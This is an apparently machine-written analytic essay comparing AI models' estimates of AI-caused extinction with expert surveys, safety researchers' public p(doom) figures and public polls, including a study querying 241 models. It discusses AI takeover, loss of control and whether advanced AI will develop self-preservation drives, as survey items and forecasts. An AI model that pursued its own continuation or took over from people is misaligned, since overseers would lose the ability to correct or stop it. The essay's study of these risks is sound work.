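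None of these surveys asked other AI researchers the same questions. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, did make that comparison. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and 111 took part. He asked how strongly they agreed with nine statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These were some of the average answers:

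| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

Of the four statements, the groups differ most on whether catastrophic risks are overstated and least on whether advanced AI will try to preserve itself. The next widest gap is on whether people could switch AIs off, so the groups may disagree more about whether people could stop AIs than about what AIs will try to do. But very few safety researchers answered. Every average in the first column is a whole number divided by seven, so there must have been seven of them. Most came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded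 the survey. The gap on switching AIs off is probably still real, because an average of 1.29 among seven people means at least five strongly disagreed. The gap on self-preservation would vanish if one person had answered three points lower.

Field also asked how well people knew certain ideas from AI safety, including instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation. He writes in his abstract that only 21% had heard of it, but in his results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. About 16% knew a little about it. The other 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, so most of these AI experts did not know one of the main arguments for the danger.

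People who knew the idea better were less likely to say that the risks are overstated, though the correlation was weak (−0.23). Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it, but his data allow other explanations. The sample includes safety researchers, who know the vocabulary because of their jobs, so some of the correlation may reflect the difference between them and everyone else. People who are already worried also have more reason to read about the subject.

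Since Field didn't ask for probabilities, an auditor can't use his survey to judge a model that answers 10%. The auditor could give a model the nine statements and compare its ratings with each column, but seven people are too few to represent the field.

### What individuals have said

The public mostly hears from safety researchers one at a time. These are five of the estimates that circulated in the autumn of 2026:

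| Person | Estimate | Event | Time limit | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | more than 10% | AI kills all humans | ten years | none stated |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly OpenAI and Google DeepMind | about 50% | human extinction | none reported | none reported |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | at least 10% | AI causes human extinction | none reported | none reported |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% to 20% | AI causes human extinction | none reported | none reported |
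| Paul Christiano, OpenAI Foundation board | about 50% | AI takes over | none reported | developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can |

Hubinger's estimate is the most precise. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* reports that he considers the risk from existing models low but worries about future systems that can improve themselves. His colleague Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, supported him without giving a number. The critic Newport quotes Marks as saying that "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" could happen within a few years, which covers more outcomes and a shorter period than Hubinger's estimate.

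Palisade Research released interviews with Irving and Nanda after Coxon's resignation. Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale*, an Italian account, reports that Irving compared humanity's chance of extinction to a coin toss and that Nanda called his own 10% estimate ridiculously high. Nanda meant that nobody should accept such a risk, not that the estimate was mistaken.

Hinton's range is older than the September dispute. Axios gives it without a time limit. *What Are the Odds?* (2026), a newsletter, attaches a limit of 30 years but describes the event as a catastrophe rather than extinction. This is weak support for the limit, and it shows how easily the details change when people repeat a number. Axios also reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. That description is too vague for any question to a model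 to match it.

Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, gave a coin-flip estimate of AI risk in November 2026. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026) applies that estimate only to the case where developers rush. He hopes they will do better, so his unconditional estimate is presumably lower, although he thinks the risk would remain exceptionally high even with realistic policies. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) reports a second figure from the podcast, which concerns what AI could do rather than what it will do. It is a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year.

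Irving and Christiano both give odds of about 50%, but Irving's estimate is for extinction and Christiano's is for an AI takeover. Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, guesses that a takeover would lead to extinction about a quarter of the time. On that guess, Christiano's estimate implies about a 12% chance of extinction, which is close to Hubinger's figure and about a quarter of Irving's. Quoting the two 50% estimates together without saying what each one covers would hide this difference.

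### A list of statements is not a distribution

These numbers don't show what safety researchers typically estimate. Even if every speaker had meant the same event, nobody knows how many safety researchers gave no estimate or what they think. Bensinger knew that 73 of the people he invited did not reply, though not what they thought.

Palisade's interviews show how the selection happens. Smartmania reports that Palisade recorded 22 conversations, had published 12, and acknowledges in its FAQ that the sample is not representative. *About Palisade*, in a version from January 2025, lists the organization's aims as making policymakers aware of AI risks and slowing potentially dangerous research. The twelve interviews therefore can't show what share of lab employees would give estimates like Irving's or Nanda's, though none of this makes either estimate insincere.

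The statements also depend on one another. Hubinger and Marks were both replying to Coxon, and journalists then asked Hinton about Hubinger's number. "More than 10%" and "at least 10%" are lower limits, not estimates, so averaging them with Irving's 50% would be meaningless. Someone who speaks often, such as Christiano, can also appear in a list several times with different numbers.

It's also unclear which way the bias runs. Striking numbers attract reporters, which should push a list of public estimates upwards. But Bensinger suspected that people with high estimates often stay quiet because they don't want to sound like doomsday prophets or start a panic. His anonymous survey seemed to support this, since its results were roughly the fourth highest of about 15 estimates one reader had collected. The same reader pointed out, however, that three other anonymous surveys had given notably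 lower figures. Because the evidence is mixed, an auditor can't correct a list of statements by adding or subtracting a few points.

### Knowledge or selection

Safety researchers' high estimates may reflect their knowledge of the arguments and the systems, or they may mostly reflect the worry that drew them to the field. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) supports the first reading. It argues that it would be reckless not to take lab employees seriously, given their access to unreleased models, but concedes that outsiders can't check such vague warnings.

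There is decent evidence that people who already believed AI was dangerous were more likely to become safety researchers. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that many of the most prominent researchers say Yudkowsky's writings on existential risk, or his Harry Potter fan fiction, shaped their decision to join the field. It also quotes David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, who recalls that until quite recently most academics wrote the field off as "very fringe". Someone who joined when colleagues thought the work disreputable probably needed a strong belief in the danger. In *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?*, Shapira (2026) interviews a more recent entrant, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, who became alarmed in 2023 and later took a job at the UK AI Security Institute.

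Anecdotes like hers establish the order of events for one person, but the order also matters for the whole group. Suppose 1,000 computer science students estimate the risk, with a median of 5%, and only the 50 most worried, who all say at least 30%, go into AI safety. If ten years of work changes none of their minds, a survey of the field will find a median of at least 30%. It would find the same if 50 typical students had joined at 5% and the evidence had raised their estimates to the same level. The field's median should change an outsider's estimate a lot in the second case, but in the first it adds little to the students' original answers.

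Selection reduces how much the agreement of many safety researchers should count, because they may have agreed before any of them did the work. Their estimates could still be right, since people may join a field because they noticed a real danger early. Their claim to superior knowledge also has limits. Field's safety researchers knew the safety concepts better than their colleagues did, but were slightly less familiar with technical machine learning. They were seven people from a fellowship, so this result may not apply to the safety staff at Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

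### Data that could separate the two readings

The most useful data would be estimates people gave before entering the field. MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with mentors, could collect them. Transformer reports that applications to MATS rose roughly twentyfold in three years and that it is nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. MATS could ask every applicant for a probability, then ask again two years later, including those it rejected. If both groups began at 25%, the field's high estimates would mostly come from who chooses to enter it. If the successful applicants' estimates rose much more than the others', the work would have changed them. Because MATS does not choose at random, the fairest comparison would be between people who narrowly got in and people who narrowly missed.

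Even if new staff raised their estimates of AI risk, the cause could be the arguments they learn, the influence of worried colleagues, or both, since people often drift towards the opinions around them.

Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher controls who reads which arguments. Field randomly gave his participants one of four short texts: three warnings about technology, including a passage by Stuart Russell on AI alignment and a dramatic scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a news article that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated fell slightly after reading, but the data were too weak to show that the texts had an effect. Only 87 people got past the reading stage, about 22 for each text, so the test could have detected only a large effect. The result counts against the idea that experts are sceptical merely because nobody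 has shown them a good summary. It is much weaker evidence on whether deep knowledge raises estimates, since reading a five-minute excerpt is a poor substitute for years of study.

In the 2022 tournament, months of argument barely moved the superforecasters or the experts they disagreed with. This also suggests that the high estimates in AI safety are less likely to come from arguments heard on the job. But the participants had mostly formed their views already, and a student new to the subject may be easier to persuade. The AI Impacts respondents who had thought most about the subject gave a median of 9%, only a little above their colleagues' median and far below that of Bensinger's respondents.

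Estimates from people who have left the field, and not just an employer, could also help. Alex Turner resigned from Google DeepMind over a military contract and puts his p(doom) at 25%, according to Shapira's *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*. His estimate is a little more credible because nobody at the company can now reward or punish him for it. But he still considers the risk serious, so his case doesn't show what happens to people who stop believing in it. Those people have a reason to find other work, and their departure would raise the field's median even if nobody who stayed had changed their mind. A survey of everyone who worked in AI safety in, say, 2020, including those who have since left, would remove that distortion.

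### Who counts as a safety researcher

An auditor has to decide whose estimates to use, and the choice can change the baseline considerably. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* recalls a survey from 2012 to 2014 of two groups that both had some claim to be AI experts. People in philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20%, compared with around 7% among technical AI researchers.

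Who counts as an AI safety researcher is just as contested. One critic of the summit survey thought the people invited represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. Others thought such a gathering might underrepresent some groups, including campaigners for a pause in AI development and academic machine-learning researchers. Another complaint was that people who worry about present harms from AI often call themselves AI ethicists, and so would be unlikely to attend. Adding pause campaigners would probably raise the median risk estimate, while adding ethicists would probably lower it.

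Interview studies have the same sampling problem. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on 17 conversations, acknowledges that everyone interviewed was already at least somewhat convinced that AI is an existential risk. In a discussion of the project, *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture*, one commenter doubted that a "representative sample" of the field even makes sense, and thought such projects should openly use editorial judgement instead. That seems too pessimistic, because a surveyor could fix a list of organisations or conferences in advance and sample from it at random, as AI Impacts does with its six venues. Readers could then dispute the list. But the estimate would still depend heavily on which list was chosen. In 2021, a baseline of only MIRI staff would have had a median of 70% on Bensinger's second question, and one of only OpenAI staff would have had 26%.

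The auditor should therefore name the group used as the baseline and ask the model the same question that group was asked. A model that always answered 10% would match the median of the 75-person survey, but its answer would be a third of Bensinger's median for misaligned systems and lower than the estimates of more than three-quarters of the people at the summit.

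## Public opinion polls

Pollsters rarely ask the public for a probability. They usually offer phrases such as "somewhat likely" or "moderate risk" and report the share of people who chose each one. The 53% in a headline like "53% think AI is likely to destroy humanity" is therefore a share of people, and can't be compared directly with a model's probability estimate of 10% or with the median estimates from researchers, forecasters and safety staff.

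### Four American polls

The 53% comes from a poll that YouGov (2025) ran for Yahoo News. From 23 to 27 October 2025, it asked 1,770 US adults how likely several predictions about AI were to "come true at some point in the future". For "AI will destroy humanity", 20% chose "very likely", 34% "somewhat likely", 32% "not very likely" and 14% "not likely at all". (The first two total 53% rather than 54% because of rounding.) YouGov set no time limit and did not define "destroy", so respondents may have pictured anything from a ruined society in ten years to extinction in a thousand.

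Public First, a London polling company, surveyed 2,064 US adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026, within a week of Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20% saw a "significant" risk and 26% a "moderate" one, for a total of 63%.

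Two other polls in 2026 included questions that explicitly mentioned extinction. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes an Ipsos poll for ABC News and The Washington Post.

| Poll | Date | Answers counted | Share |
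|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for Yahoo News | October 2025 | "very" or "somewhat" likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
| The Argument | May–June 2026 | likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Public First for Politico | September 2026 | at least a "moderate" risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| Ipsos for ABC News and The Washington Post | October 2026 | "high risk" of human extinction due to the growth of AI | 33% |

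The results range from 27% to 63% within a year, and I would not attribute much of that spread to people changing their minds. "Destroy humanity" is looser than "extinction", some polls sampled registered voters and others all adults, and the answer scales differ. A patient told of a 10% chance of dying in surgery would call that a high risk, but would not call death likely. Someone who puts extinction at 10% could therefore count as worried in the Public First and Ipsos polls and unworried in the other two.

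### Why "somewhat likely" is not a probability

Converting the phrases in the Yahoo News poll into probabilities gives very different estimates depending on the values assigned. If "very likely" means 90%, "somewhat likely" 65%, "not very likely" 20% and "not likely at all" 2%, the mean estimate is about 47%. But people may use the phrases more loosely when the subject is the end of the world. If they mean 50%, 10%, 1% and 0%, the mean is about 14%. The median respondent chose "somewhat likely", so the median is 65% under the first set of values and 10% under the second. A model that answers 10% could therefore be far below the public's median estimate or equal to it, and the poll can't settle which.

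Other answers in the same poll suggest that many people used "likely" loosely. YouGov found that 61% thought it likely that AI will keep improving but "never surpass human intelligence", while 63% thought it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that humans could no longer control it. At least 24% must therefore have called both predictions likely, although it is hard to see how both could come true. Two incompatible events can't each have a probability above 50%, so these people either meant something weaker by "likely" or did not compare their answers.

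A majority also chose "likely" for each of the five predictions YouGov listed, including that AI will help to cure cancer and stop climate change. Perhaps people do expect all of these outcomes, but some may tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster presents.

Only 47% expected AI to have a mostly negative effect on humanity, though 53% thought it likely to destroy humanity. So at least 6% of respondents considered destruction likely without expecting the overall effect to be mostly negative. Their answers make much more sense if they took "somewhat likely" to mean a modest chance rather than more than half.

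Conditions in a question add to the difficulty. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns against dangerous AI development, half of Americans think significant harm to humanity is "very likely" if companies build advanced AI without proper safeguards. That is two and a half times the share who told YouGov in October 2025 that AI was very likely to destroy humanity. But significant harm is much less severe than destruction, and someone who expects proper safeguards could agree with the statement and still feel fairly safe.

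### When the public gives numbers

Asking for a number avoids having to interpret phrases, but members of the public give unstable numbers. In the "1 in X" experiment, changing the answer format and giving a few examples of rare events lowered their answers almost a millionfold.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a Harvard survey from March 2026, gave people seven probability ranges with labels, such as "5–20% (unlikely)", "40–60% (roughly a coin flip)" and "80–95% (very likely)". Readers can therefore at least see which range a respondent who ticked "very likely" agreed to. But anyone who thinks the risk is 30% and considers that alarmingly high has to choose between the accurate number and a label that conveys their concern, because the 20–40% range is labelled "possible but unlikely".

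The respondents had come to hear Nate Soares, president of MIRI, talk about a book he co-wrote, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Of about 180 attendees, 89 answered the survey both before and after the event. The survey used the AI Impacts question on extinction or disempowerment, with an added instruction to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Before Soares spoke, the median answer was in the 40–60% range and the mean was 50.5%.

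These results are not a usable estimate of public opinion, because people who attend an evening event for a book with that title probably already worry about AI or are unusually curious about it. Almost half said they had heard or read "a great deal" about the arguments or rated their knowledge as "expert level". Attendees who had read little arrived with estimates similar to those of the self-described experts, which is consistent with the sample being skewed mainly by who chose to attend.

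Some people may also have chosen the middle range because they had no idea. Before the event, only 17% were very or completely confident in their answer, and "roughly a coin flip" is a natural choice for someone who doesn't know. If many respondents chose it for that reason, the 50% partly measures ignorance.

The audience was also more likely than the wider public to consider the danger a priority. In July 2023 YouGov asked 1,001 US voters whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and 70% agreed. About 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed in a 2024 survey. At the event, 93% agreed before hearing the talk. Agreement with the same statement therefore depended on who was in the sample, and the lowest and highest figures both come from Harvard.

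### Polls outside the United States

Public First put the Politico question to more than 2,000 people each in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Spain over the same three days in September 2026. According to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, a Ukrainian account, between 55% and 65% of people, depending on the country, saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, while between 22% and 33% thought the risk very low or non-existent. Irtafax sensibly warns that these figures reflect public fears and are not a scientific estimate of the probability.

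Americans were more likely to choose the most extreme answer. In the United States, 17% thought humanity would almost certainly be destroyed, compared with an average of 12% across the six countries. If that is a simple average, the figure for the other five countries is about 11%. Americans may be more pessimistic, but the interviewers presumably translated the question into French, German and Spanish, and "moderate" and "almost certain" may not mean quite the same thing in every language.

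Opinion on policy varied less. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian report on the same poll, says support for pausing further AI development across the six countries ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in the United Kingdom.

The share is larger still when a poll asks about concern. When YouGov polled 1,287 British adults, 75% said they were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity (29% very concerned and 45% somewhat concerned). A person could be somewhat concerned about this while holding almost any estimate of the risk above zero.

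### The same question for experts and the public

In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults, about half or more of every age group were more concerned than excited about AI. In Pew's 2025 study, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of US adults.

Experts are probably more optimistic than the public, but the size of that 39-point gap depends on how pollsters ask. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public expected a positive impact over the same length of time. The experts' share is nearly the same in both studies, but the public's is more than twice as high in the panel. The public's lower figure has some support from an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026, in which 17% expected a positive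 impact over the next decade and 42% a negative one.

Poll results may differ partly because some polls offer a middle answer and others don't. In the October 2025 poll, YouGov offered "equally positive and negative" and "not sure", and only 10% said AI would be mostly positive for humanity. In the October 2026 Ipsos poll, 42% called AI good for society and 57% bad, which leaves almost nobody in between. The questions also differ, and the polls were a year apart, but public opinion of AI worsened over that year, so the change in opinion can't explain why the later poll found four times as many optimists.

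Pew's comparison is good evidence that experts are more hopeful than the public about AI as a whole. It is weak evidence about their views on extinction, because people can be both hopeful and fearful about AI, as the AI Impacts respondents were. A model could be as optimistic as Pew's experts and still give a far higher or lower risk of extinction than researchers do.

A closer match on extinction is a YouGov survey that asked Americans whether they were concerned that a technology would cause the end of the human race. Among the public, 41% were concerned and 45% were not. Among people who had ever worked in the technology industry, 43% were concerned and 51% were not, so they differed from the public mainly in being less likely to be unsure. The question covered every technology, including nuclear weapons, and people who have worked in the industry, for example in software sales, are not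 necessarily AI experts.

People who think they know more about AI seem to worry more about extinction. In a late 2024 YouGov survey of 1,110 US adults, reported by MarketingProfs, 36% were concerned that AI might end the human race, compared with 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI. Worry may have led some people to learn about AI, as it may have led some AI Impacts respondents to think more about the risk. Respondents also rated their own knowledge, which many people do badly.

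### How quickly opinion moves

Since 2023, YouGov has asked Americans how concerned they are about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race. That year, 46% of the 20,810 adults surveyed were very or somewhat concerned. By late 2024 the figure had fallen to 36%, although AI systems had improved a great deal. In mid-2025, YouGov reported that concern had risen again since March. Public concern evidently doesn't track the technology in any simple way, and may depend more on how much people are hearing about the danger at the time.

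Public concern also depends on politics. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and September 2026, concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. President Trump has called the warnings a hoax. An auditor who uses "the public" as a baseline is averaging over a gap between liberals and conservatives that has grown from three points to 17.

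In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September 2026, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society was 39%, up from 36% in August, but a three-point rise could easily be chance with samples of that size.

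SmarterArticles goes further and claims that belief in the danger "rose on cue" after the warnings, citing the 63% in the Politico poll. It compares this with the 53% from October 2025, but that figure came from a different pollster with a different scale, and "moderate risk" is easier to agree with than "somewhat likely". Belief may well have risen, though. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, on a poll from 18 to 21 September, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* both suggest a rise.

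Public opinion of AI was already worsening before Coxon resigned. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found in March that 55% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% in April 2025. Semafor reports a similar rise in a poll by Bentley University and Gallup, from 31% to nearly 40% in a year. The September news may have accelerated this trend, but a single poll taken that week can't separate the effect of the news from the existing trend.

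The Harvard event is a cleaner test, because the same people answered the same question twice, about an hour apart. Their median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but this exaggerates the change, since a median reported as a range can only move by a whole range. The mean rose by about six points, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. Still, nine of the 15 who had known little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Some of them may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker, who also co-wrote the study. If an hour of argument can change newcomers' estimates this much, a month of alarming headlines could plausibly move a national poll by several points, and a few months of calmer news could move it back.

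### Should the public be the baseline?

Assistants serve the public, and the public would bear the consequences of a catastrophe. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Senator Bernie Sanders's complaint in September 2026 that "the public has had virtually no input into the AI revolution". If a few companies' assistants tell hundreds of millions of people that the danger is negligible, while most of those people disagree, the companies are using great influence that nobody voted to give them. Using public opinion as the baseline would be a check on that influence.

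One objection to using polls as a baseline is that popular estimates can be wrong. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* raises this objection to the Politico poll, warning against assuming that majority opinion on this question is "a good proxy for reality". People who ask an assistant for a probability presumably want to know about the danger, not about public opinion. In YouGov's October 2025 poll, 41% of those who had used chatbots named answering factual questions among their top three uses, more than named any other use.

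A public baseline would also be circular. If a developer trained its assistant to match public opinion while the public got more and more of its beliefs from assistants, each would confirm the other. An early mistake could then last for a long time without new evidence to support it.

People may also not hold these beliefs firmly. Jain reports that only 6% of voters ranked AI among their two most important issues, although 27% thought extinction from AI likely. A quarter of all voters thought AI could cause human extinction but did not rank it in their top two. They might feel helpless or expect extinction to happen long after their deaths. But a sincere belief that everyone is likely to die would probably affect a person's priorities more, so I suspect that many of these answers express unease more than a forecast.

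The democratic argument is much stronger when the question is what to do. In the Politico poll, 48% of Americans wanted to pause AI development to reduce the risks and 31% wanted to continue. These are preferences, not factual estimates, and that difference affects what a neutral answer should contain. An assistant can accurately report the 48% to a user who asks about a pause. It can also report the 63%, provided it gives the wording and does not present the number as the chance of extinction.

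## Model answers scored against each baseline

Polls of the public rarely produce a probability to compare with a model's answer, but researchers, forecasters and safety staff have all given numbers. In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 models the general extinction-or-disempowerment question, word for word, and the median answer was 10%. That is twice the median among machine-learning researchers in 2023, equal to their median in 2024, and less than half the median at the 2026 safety summit.

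### How the study worked

Kauk used OpenRouter, a commercial service that offers models from many developers. On 5 November 2026 its catalogue listed 344 distinct models. Kauk kept the 249 whose descriptions presented them as general-purpose and left out those made for coding, role-play, image generation and other special tasks. Six never gave a usable answer, and Kauk could not assign the developers of two others to a region. The remaining 241 came from 33 developers, 17 in the United States and 13 in China.

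The next day Kauk sent the same message to every model five times at each of its reasoning settings, which control how much it reasons before answering. The models had no web access and no other instructions. Each reply had to contain a best estimate, a range that the model was 90% confident contained the true probability, the most likely main cause from a list of four, and a short explanation. The 3,330 requests cost about $35, and 97% of the replies were usable.

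Five runs were necessary because a single answer is a poor guide to a model's usual answer. Lasting differences between models and settings accounted for only about 54% of the variation among single answers, and the rest was chance variation between runs. For averages of five answers, the share was 85%. By a rough calculation from these figures, a single answer typically differs from the model's average by about four percentage points, so a user who asks an assistant once and gets 6% learns little about whether its usual answer is 6% or 10%.

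### What the models answered

The models' mean answer was 10.2% and their median 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. The 1,321 researchers who answered the same question in 2023 disagreed far more. The middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%, and their standard deviation was 23.0 percentage points, compared with 4.6 for the models. This comparison slightly overstates the gap, because each researcher answered once while each model's figure is an average of five answers. Without the averaging, the models' standard deviation would be nearer six points, still about a quarter of the researchers'.

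Price made the clearest difference. A typical model's estimate rose from 7.0% at a price of $0.03 per million input tokens (word fragments) to 13.2% at $16. Against the researchers' 2024 median of 10%, the cheap model understates the risk and the expensive one overstates it, so whether a user gets an understatement or an overstatement could depend on how much they pay.

Kauk used price as a proxy for capability and describes the result as more capable models giving higher risk estimates. Price is an imperfect proxy, since it also depends on hardware costs and competition. Even if greater capability does lead to higher estimates, better judgement is only one possible explanation. Larger models also tend to memorize more of their training text, some of which contains alarming estimates.

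Newer models agreed with each other more than older ones did, but they did not give higher estimates. The standard deviation was 5.5 points among models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 among those released since then. Models from Chinese developers gave somewhat higher estimates than American ones, though a joint test of all the regions fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

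More reasoning barely changed the models' best estimate but widened the range around it, mostly upwards. Compared with medium effort, the upper end was 1.5 points lower without reasoning and 2.7 points higher at maximum effort. Researchers who had thought more about the subject, however, gave higher estimates. The model result is the better test of what extra thinking does, because Kauk set the effort level for the same models, whereas the researchers chose how much to think about AI risk. But the researchers' higher estimates could still come from learning, because years spent on a subject bring new information that a model doesn't get by reasoning for longer.

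In 88% of the answers, models named loss of control over AI as the most likely main cause of a catastrophe. They named competition between companies or countries in 10%, accidents and failures within organisations in 1%, and malicious use in almost none. Each answer could name only one cause, so a model that gave loss of control a 40% chance of being the main cause and each of the other three 20% would name it every time. No human group has answered the same question, so there is no baseline for this result.

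### Limits of the match

Although Kauk copied the question exactly, the models saw it in a different context than the researchers did. The same message listed the four causes, with examples such as engineered pandemics, autonomous weapons and AI systems that only appear to be under control. Because a model processes the whole message before it writes a number, this list could push its estimate up. In the "1 in X" experiment, a list of rare misfortunes may have helped to push the public's estimates down. The researchers had some preparation too, but theirs covered good outcomes as well as bad ones. The size of the list's effect on the models is unknown because Kauk analysed only one version of the prompt. Leaving the list out of half the requests would measure it.

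Kauk acknowledges using a single English prompt and notes that different wording, languages and contexts could test how firmly models hold to 10%. Each model also counts equally in the results, although a few presumably handle most users' questions, so the median model's answer may differ from the one a typical user gets. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 helped with the coding, analysis and writing. Kauk checked its work and published the raw answers, so others can repeat the analysis.

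The study seems to be the only one so far to compare models' estimates of AI risk with those of a human group on this scale. An earlier paper, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), mentions that Anthropic's 2022 models claimed AI was not an existential threat to humanity. Those models would have understated the risk against every baseline here.

### The scores

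The table shows how an answer of 10% scores against each group's estimate, using the figures given earlier for researchers, tournament forecasters and summit attendees. The safety baseline is the median from *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, which covers the February 2026 summit.

The last two rows are newer. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports results from the ninth round of its expert panel, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The institute asked the panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within five years, under two scenarios for progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario AI is only a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

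The "ratio" column divides 10% by the group's estimate, so a number above 1 means that the models' answer is higher than the group's.

| Baseline | Collected | Estimate | Ratio | Odds ratio | Difference in event or time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers, median | 2023 | 5% | 2.0 | 2.1 | none |
| Researchers, mean | 2023 | 16.2% | 0.62 | 0.57 | none |
| Researchers, median | 2024 | 10% | 1.0 | 1.0 | none |
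| Researchers, mean | 2024 | 18.3% | 0.55 | 0.50 | none |
| Superforecasters, median | 2022 | 0.38% | 26 | 29 | extinction only, by 2100 |
| AI experts in the tournament, median | 2022 | 3% | 3.3 | 3.6 | extinction only, by 2100 |
| Superforecasters, median | 2022 | 2.13% | 4.7 | 5.1 | AI kills over 10% of people, by 2100 |
| AI experts in the tournament, median | 2022 | 12% | 0.83 | 0.81 | AI kills over 10% of people, by 2100 |
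| Safety summit, median | 2026 | 25% | 0.40 | 0.33 | any cause, by 2100 |
| Expert panel, slow progress, median | 2026 | 2% | 5.0 | 5.4 | AI kills over 10% of people, by 2100, conditional |
| Expert panel, rapid progress, median | 2026 | 10% | 1.0 | 1.0 | AI kills over 10% of people, by 2100, conditional |

The models' median of 10% is higher than five of these estimates, lower than four and equal to two. The first two rows are the median and mean of the same 1,321 researchers' answers to one survey question. The models' median is double the researchers' median, but the models' mean of 10.2% is less than two-thirds of the researchers' mean. The models' answers are so close together that their mean and median are almost the same, whereas a minority of very high answers pulls the researchers' mean far above their median. Someone could therefore cite the same survey to accuse the models of either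 alarmism or complacency.

The superforecasters' 0.38% leaves out disempowerment and anything after 2100, so the models could be overstating the risk by at most a factor of 26 relative to the superforecasters' view.

Greenblatt guesses that about a quarter of AI takeovers would end in extinction. (A comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* adds that he means extinction within 300 years of the takeover.) If the models' 10% referred entirely to takeovers, it would imply about a 2.5% chance of extinction, which is slightly below the tournament experts' 3% and more than six times the superforecasters' figure. Nobody has measured this conversion rate, and a different rate could change whether the models' estimate is above or below the experts', but probably not whether it is above the superforecasters'. Asking the models the tournament's own question would remove the need for a conversion,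 and it would be easy, since the whole study cost $35.

In the summit row, counting extinction from any cause should raise the attendees' estimates, while stopping at 2100 should lower them. The gap is large, but because of these two differences, we can't read much into its exact size.

The two panel rows are conditional, and the models were not told which scenario to assume. The median panel expert's overall estimate would lie between 2% and 10%, depending on how likely they think rapid progress is, so the models' 10% is at the top of that range. The experts in the 2022 tournament gave 12% for the same event even without assuming rapid progress, most likely because they were a different kind of expert. Many had links to effective altruism, whereas the panel includes economists and people from industry.

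### Ratios, odds and percentiles

The odds ratio in the first row of the table is 2.1 because 10% means odds of 1 to 9, 5% means odds of 1 to 19, and 19 divided by 9 is about 2.1. Kauk also reports most effects as odds ratios. For example, a tenfold rise in price goes with odds 1.29 times as high. For a model that answers 10%, this would correspond to a rise in the odds from 0.111 to 0.143, or an estimate of about 12.5%.

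Odds ratios are convenient because they show the same size of change whether one asks about having a catastrophe or avoiding one. Going from 5% to 10% doubles the probability of a catastrophe but lowers the probability of avoiding one only from 95% to 90%, which sounds minor. The odds change by a factor of 2.1 either way.

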